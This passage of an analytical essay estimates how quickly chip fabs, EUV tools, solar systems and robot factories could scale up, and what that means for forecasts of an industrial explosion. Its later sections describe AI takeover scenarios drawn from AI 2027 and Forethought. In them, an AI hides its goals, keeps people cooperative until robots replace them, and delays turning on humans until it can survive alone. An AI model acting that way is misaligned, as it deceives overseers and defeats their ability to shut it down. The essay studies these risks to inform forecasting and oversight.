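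Expanding that supply involves several delays in a row. Suppose Zeiss needs a year to open another plant for polishing mirrors. ASML then needs about eight months to assemble a machine and get it working in a fab, and the first wafers take three more months. The first chips from the new capacity would appear about 23 months after the decision to expand, even if every plant worked perfectly from the first day and polishing the mirrors took no time. The other parts of the machine could cause further delays.

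After that, output could rise quickly. To go from 65 machines a year to 200 in two years, ASML would have to multiply its output by about 1.75 each year. Starting from the 48 it sold in 2025, it would have to roughly double output each year. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. Fighters were far simpler than EUV machines, but the comparison suggests that the engineer's test isn't out of reach for a well-funded emergency programme.

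Chip buyers could afford to pay much more for fabs. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean estimate that Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, would earn $200 billion in revenue in 2025 on about $6 billion of yearly depreciation at TSMC's plants. Even if that depreciation rose tenfold, it would equal less than a third of Nvidia's revenue. They add that one year of Nvidia's revenue nearly equals what the five largest makers of chip equipment spent on research and investment over 25 years. But as the memory shortage shows, more money mostly buys more fabs and does less to get them running sooner.

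### When every input has to grow

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a broader objection in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that robot factories would build more robot factories and quickly cover the Nevada desert. Hossenfelder asked where they would get their materials. A company can't make far more of one advanced product unless the makers of all its components expand too, which requires more mines, transport and approvals. She agreed that AI would soon outsmart people but expected the robot revolution to take decades at best.

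Every input has to grow, but that need not take decades. Binder's input-output tables include every industry's suppliers and still give a doubling time of around a year, after a transition of several years. Growth would take decades only if something outside the tables slowed it down, such as work that robots can't do or governments that refuse permission. Hossenfelder's own example is the physics laboratory CERN, which spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next collider. AI could speed up much of that kind of planning.

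Economists call tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links limit the explosive growth that automation might otherwise cause. In the simplest version, AI does a share *X* of all work instantly, the rest takes as long as before, and every kind of output has to grow in proportion. Total output can then rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *X*), so automating half of all work would at most double output.

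In an online essay, a manufacturing engineer disputes the assumption that all industries must grow in proportion. Factories could make ten times as much without farms, law firms and hospitals doing the same. The engineer describes the economy as a network in which each industry connects to the ones it buys from, rather than as a single pipeline. If AI and robots ran a group of mines, metalworks and machine factories that mostly supplied one another, the group could keep growing even while hospitals and housebuilders didn't. Its limits would be raw materials, the speed of its machines, and anything it had to buy from outside, such as chips.

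One reader replied that the network is too dense to split up, because almost every industry is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. In the reader's view, a self-sufficient group of industries would have to be as large as a big country's economy. The essay's author agreed that the group would be huge but thought it could be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, which mostly serves consumers.

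The objection makes it unlikely that a few factories in a desert could grow independently, but it doesn't rule out this kind of growth in a large industrial country, which already has most of the necessary industries. The country would have to change how much each industry makes, which is the slow transition that Binder estimated. It would also need AI that could keep automated lines running reliably. The essay attributes most past failures of full automation to poor engineering, in which each careless change makes a process slightly less reliable and nobody notices until the failures add up.

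### Delays that come from people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI's effects to be slow for a different reason. They think AI may keep improving quickly, but many of the limits on its power are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. People have to turn AI into useful products, learn to use them, and change organizations and laws. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because the technology had to learn from use.

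Narayanan's main industrial example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) is electric power. Factories used to have one large steam engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power, which didn't work well. Factories benefited only when they spread the power around the building and arranged the machines along an assembly line, and that took 40 years to develop.

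A superhuman engineer might have suggested the new layout in the first year. Owners would still have had to rebuild their plants and retrain their workers, and many would have waited until the old equipment wore out. But a company that builds a new factory for robots has no old layout to replace. Narayanan's other example is clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Pfizer and BioNTech needed less than five months from the start of their main Covid-19 trial to the first authorization. Such delays can last for decades when nobody is in a hurry, but they don't set a hard floor.

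Binder expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways. He also argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer to doubts that rapid growth will ever happen, but it doesn't show that the first factories could open any sooner.

Narayanan has qualified the argument slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier said the argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In a July 2026 talk, Narayanan said it holds unless a future break with the past, such as self-improving AI, makes AI's effects very different from those of earlier technologies. Narayanan still doesn't expect a laboratory breakthrough to suddenly put everyone out of work.

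### Designing products without the slow steps

The case for a hard floor is weakest where engineers can change the product. Robots struggle to handle soft materials, for example, which is one reason car factories still need people. The graph essay points out that electric-car makers already replace many flexible high-voltage cables with rigid metal conductors that are easier for machines to fit. Refrigerator makers avoid handling sheets of foam by forming the foam inside the walls.

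In the fourth part of the series on industrial growth, Binder went much further and designed a solar power system to be quick to reproduce. Energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day pays back in ten days. An economy running on such panels couldn't keep growing faster than 10% a day, which would double it about every seven days.

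Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because they are built to last for decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, panels that last a year are good enough. Binder's panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. It absorbs light with two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a micrometre thick. Power for the night comes from batteries that rust iron to discharge and reverse the process to recharge.

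Binder also chose parts that factories can make quickly. The converters that raise the voltage would normally use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly. Binder used ordinary silicon instead, which makes each converter's iron core about 2.7 times as heavy.

With overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, this system pays back its energy in 10.4 days. The factories that make it also take energy to build. Including them, the highest possible growth rate per day, *r*, solves this equation:

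**10.4r + 154r² = 1**

The first term is the energy needed to make more panels, batteries and lines, and the second is the energy needed to build more factories. The second term grows faster because most factories in a rapidly growing economy are new and have had little time to make anything. The resulting growth rate is about 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Time spent building the factories and processing materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. Even if materials were delayed by up to twelve days between steps, all four versions that Binder examined could double in about ten days to a month.

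Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, longer than any other processing step, but this hardly affects the result because the parts that use these metals account for only about 4 percent of the system's energy.

These doubling times are limits that energy alone would set, and Binder doesn't present them as forecasts. Nobody makes such panels commercially. The battery's catalyst has to last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Anthropic's Claude helped with the design and estimated the size of the factories.

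The calculation also leaves out learning cycles. Engineers would have to develop and debug 36 production processes, some new, before anyone could copy the factories. They would also have to show that a panel lasts a year, by waiting a year or finding a faster test they could trust. A redesign therefore replaces a delay in every factory with a single delay at the start. If the new design took two years to perfect, the first factory would open later than one that made ordinary panels, but a thousand copies could then open much sooner than a thousand ordinary factories.

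### Do chips hold back everything else?

Solar film is unusually simple. Binder accepts that vehicles, robots and chips have longer supply chains and may be harder to make quickly. Even a solar film power system needs some chips for its power converters. A fab making these chips would have to run for 151 days before its products had taken as much energy to make as the fab itself, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelter.

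A reader of the first part of Binder's series suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital each year. Binder replied that chip production is a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that building more fabs can compensate for slow ones, but acknowledged that a chip bottleneck might be hidden in the tables' figures for a larger industry. The reader wasn't convinced that more spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough, and added that chips might not be the bottleneck for the first doubling but could become one by the fourth, when output would be 16 times as high.

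The answer depends heavily on how much computing a robot needs. Binder assumed that AI could match a human brain with one petaflop (a million billion calculations per second), although the estimate Binder used has a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. A server with eight AI chips provides about 30 petaflops and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. On Binder's assumption, it could control about 30 robots. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, each $30,000 robot would need 33 servers, costing about $14 million. Binder agrees that this would slow growth a lot, but expects the cost of running AI to fall quickly.

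Binder's central estimate is that 10 million robots working day and night would need about 2.7 million AI chips. Existing fabs could probably supply enough chips for the first few million robots, as long as robot makers could outbid companies that want the same chips for office work and AI research.

Another reader pointed out that production of older types of chip, which don't need EUV machines, should be much easier to expand. Many of a robot's parts, such as its motor controllers, can use these chips. They ran short in 2021, but mainly because companies had little incentive to expand production.

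### Months for machinery, longer for chips

The table gives rough minimum times for projects with superhuman engineers, full automation, prompt approvals and machines ordered in advance. These are judgements based on the cases above, not calculations.

| Product | Can engineers avoid the slow steps? | Minimum from groundbreaking to full output |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips, new process | Hardly, and some faults take several wafer passes to fix | About two years |
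| Advanced chips, proven process | Hardly | About a year and a half |
| Cars, robots and gears | Often, with existing parts and simpler designs | Six months to a year |
| Simple goods made on standard machines in an existing building | Usually | Weeks to a few months |

The difference comes mainly from the length of a learning cycle. A gear maker can cut a gear, measure it and adjust the machine on the same day, so ten learning cycles might take two weeks. Ten full passes through an advanced chip process, one after another, take two and a half years.

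Even gears have one slow test, which is for durability. A robot maker may want its gear units to last 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months of continuous use. Engineers can shorten the test by using heavier loads, but they have to check that the gears still wear out as they would in normal use. A company could also sell the robots before the test is finished and replace any gears that fail. That risk is easier to accept for a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse than for an aircraft.

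## What scale-up times imply for industrial-explosion and takeover forecasts

Even with superhuman engineers and full automation, machinery might take months to reach full production, and advanced chips up to two years. These delays barely slow improvements in AI software, which don't require factories. But they largely determine how soon robots could replace human workers, and therefore how soon an AI or a government could do without people's help.

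### Lags from history

Some forecasters start from how long earlier technologies took. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could travel in space. A rocket first reached space 41 years later, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It was a V-2, a missile that Germany was already mass-producing. German chemists had made synthetic rubber by 1909, but the United States had almost no industry producing it until the Second World War.

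A determined effort needs far less time than these gaps suggest, because for most of those years hardly anyone was paying for the work or wanted the product. The German army didn't start its rocket programme until the early 1930s. Building the American synthetic rubber industry took only four years once the war cut off most natural rubber.

Other forecasters divide the historical lags by an expected speed-up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress in ten years. At that pace, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in about three years, would have taken three or four months. They expect progress to be slower where experiments are slow or expensive. If half of the project's three years went on thinking and half on physical work, and AI made only the thinking ten times as fast, the project would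 still take about 20 months.

Famous crash programmes can also make the delay look too short, since people remember the ones that succeeded.

### Three loops, only one of which needs new factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could help produce better AI, each with its own delay. The last column of the table gives the possible growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

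| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates with this loop alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| AI designs better chips | Many months to adapt fabs and make the chips | 65% | About a million-fold |
| AI and robots make more chips | Years to build new fabs | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

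Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out regulation and conflict.

Delays in building and starting factories matter most in the third loop. If a new fab took a year and a half to build and start, developers could train six generations of AI models, at three months each, before its first chips arrived. As long as the software loop kept accelerating, a shortage of new fabs would do little to limit AI's intelligence.

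But Forethought estimates even odds that the software loop will accelerate. If it doesn't, further progress would depend on better chips and eventually on more fabs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousand-fold before progress slows. In another, the delays hold AI progress to roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace at first, and it becomes extremely fast only later. Companies in a hurry would probably improve their software first, then design chips that existing fabs could make, and build new fabs last.

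### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast that includes factories is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. Scott Alexander explains its reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. *AI 2027* rejects some sceptics' view that a lack of computing power will slow AI progress, so its AI is already superintelligent when the factory building starts. These sceptics also think that factory construction will slow automation, so AI progress and automation will have to wait for each other and change will take decades.

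The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States and China race ahead and set up special economic zones that are free of the usual red tape. Human workers build factories there, following an AI's instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and the zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the other, the leading American AI company first slows down to make its AI safer. In February 2028 it starts buying car factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting 10 percent of its car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The company expects output of all kinds of robots to reach a million a month by the middle of the year.

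Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that factories convert about five times as fast as in the Second World War, and acknowledge that this is faster than any conversion in history. They think it plausible because an AI could guide every worker and track every supplier at once. They also cite a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They are very sceptical of the remark, and would have forecast much faster growth if they had believed it.

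The conversion time is more plausible than the output. Converting a car-engine plant in wartime took 23 months, which a fivefold speed-up would cut to less than five. Carmakers today already switch plants to a new model in six to ten months.

The data centre is weak evidence about the ramp-up that follows, because its builders mostly installed machines that other companies had already debugged. Musk had less success with the Model 3, whose production lines were new.

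Parts would be a problem too. If the first 100,000 robots a month were humanoids, they would need more than twice the world's current output of the scarcest type of reducer. Denain and Rivière estimate that a square foot of factory makes about as many humanoids as cars in a year. This supports the one-for-one swap, but it also means that a million humanoids a month would need about as much factory space as the whole American car industry. The target would be much easier to reach with simpler machines, since the world already makes more than a million drones a month.

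Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about a year for the growth that follows. One of their arguments is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant, for example, produces about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes. But most of the cars' weight arrives as steel, batteries and finished parts, so the comparison, like Forethought's ratio, leaves out the suppliers. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect even faster growth at first, because the robot economy could buy what it needs from the human one. That would work only where suppliers had spare capacity.

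Their more recent forecasts have mostly changed the dates for AI. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again. In the group's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't intervened. If the robots still followed about a year later, the date for reaching a million a month would move to about 2031.

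AI Futures Project still considers the factory side unsettled. Its *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, includes robot doubling times in realistic scenarios and calls Binder's series the best analysis its author knows of.

### Would slow factories delay a takeover?

Forethought argues that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. An AI that runs in today's data centres needs people to repair the power grid and replace broken chips, so it would soon stop working if it harmed them. Until robots could do those jobs, even a hostile AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive and cooperative. Each extra year spent building robots and fabs would give people another year to discover the AI's goals and shut it down.

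*AI 2027* follows this logic in its race ending, where the AI doesn't turn on people until 2030. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AIs are in no rush and wait until they are extremely likely to survive on their own.

But an AI could gain power without building anything. Companies, armies and power grids already exist, and people could keep running them on an AI's advice without knowing its goals. In *AI 2027*, officials come to rely on the AI as an adviser, and people's last plausible chance of controlling their future comes in December 2027, before the robot economy exists. People are then paid well to do much of the early construction.

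Slow factory scale-up would therefore prolong an AI's dependence on people much more than it would prolong people's ability to overrule the AI. That ability depends mainly on how much authority people hand over, and they can hand it over quickly. The delay would still be valuable, because an AI that depends on millions of workers has to keep their cooperation and could lose it if anyone exposed its plans. But people would benefit only if they could still switch the AI off and used the time to find out what it was trying to do.

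### What a two-year lead is worth

Factory speed also matters if people stay in control, because countries would compete. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the economy doubled every six months, the same lead would mean 16 times. Binder expects an automated economy to produce more of every kind of weapon than any rival, and to need few workers or soldiers.

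A lead would be worth less in the first few years. Energy production would take about four years to double the first time, so a country two years ahead at that stage would produce only about 1.4 times as much energy as its rival. A country that started later could also copy factories that already worked, if it could get the designs and the machines.

Building quickly could matter as much as starting early. Suppose two countries start with equal output and have machines that would produce 80 percent of their own value in new machines each year. New factories take nine months to start producing in one country and two years in the other, roughly the gap between China and the West today. The one-industry equation implies that output doubles about every 15 months in the first country and every 22 months in the second. After six years, the first country produces about 2.6 times as much as the second.

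Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States, but one that needed new chip factories might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could develop advanced AI later than their rivals but still achieve industrial dominance first. These countries would still need chips and capable AI systems, which a rival might refuse to sell them.

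The podcast also discusses the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could be like having technology 30 years ahead. That seems to overstate the advantage of an economy that has only copied its existing factories, because it would have more weapons but not better ones. The comparison would be fairer if the extra output also paid for research.

Competition would also make it harder for any country to choose to build slowly. Binder argues that if one country banned the robots, production would move to another country, which would soon be much richer.

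### Would anyone see it coming?

A rapid industrial build-up would be hard to hide. Large construction sites are visible from space, shipments of EUV machines would be easy to notice, and reducer makers would receive unusual orders months before the robots appeared. A new fab might give more than a year of warning and a new robot factory about six months, but a converted car plant would give less because the building is already there. AI software could improve without any of these signs.

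People would find it harder to tell whether the build-up was dangerous, because a robot factory that will make its owners rich looks the same as one that will help an AI replace them. In *AI 2027*, everyone can see the factories spreading, but investors are making fortunes and nothing terrible has happened, so people trust the AI more each week and ridicule the researchers who warned of disaster.

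People also need time to act on a warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy believed the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Six months would give governments far more time than they had in that crisis, but it is still a short time for negotiating a treaty on robot factories.

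Such a treaty would also have to specify what inspectors should count. AI Futures Project has considered tradable limits on robot production but points out that robots, unlike AI chips, have no natural measure of performance. A simple count of robots would treat a toy drone the same as a heavy industrial arm. Inspectors might do better to count scarce parts such as precision reducers, at least until engineers designed robots that didn't need them.

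### Estimating one technology at a time

Much of this disagreement is about the abilities of future AI, while few people have worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build. In July 2026 Epoch AI called for more of that work and proposed three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, including how many copies there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
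3. Estimate how long the AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Binder's solar power system was the only public example Epoch AI could think of. Most other work either forecasts GDP, which may be little help in predicting when a particular technology will arrive, or compares robots with fast-breeding animals, a comparison Epoch AI considers weak evidence.

Epoch AI argues that forecasters can start with a billion AIs that merely match the best human experts, in reply to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Anything those AIs could build within a few years, smarter ones could build too, and for anything else, forecasters would at least know which extra abilities to argue about.

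Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. In response, Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years before they were in use, though it admits that it chose successes. Both men also showed that something was possible without establishing when it would happen, which a scale-up forecast has to estimate.

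The method would suit *AI 2027*'s figure of a million robots a month. A forecaster could specify the mix of humanoids, vehicles and factory machines, and assume that superhuman engineers direct human workers. The forecaster would then need a parts list, the lead time for each scarce part, and the number of learning cycles before the production lines ran well. The number of learning cycles, which Binder's solar design leaves out, is the hardest of these to estimate. A few trial projects in which AI helps start real production lines would probably improve the estimate more than another economic model would.
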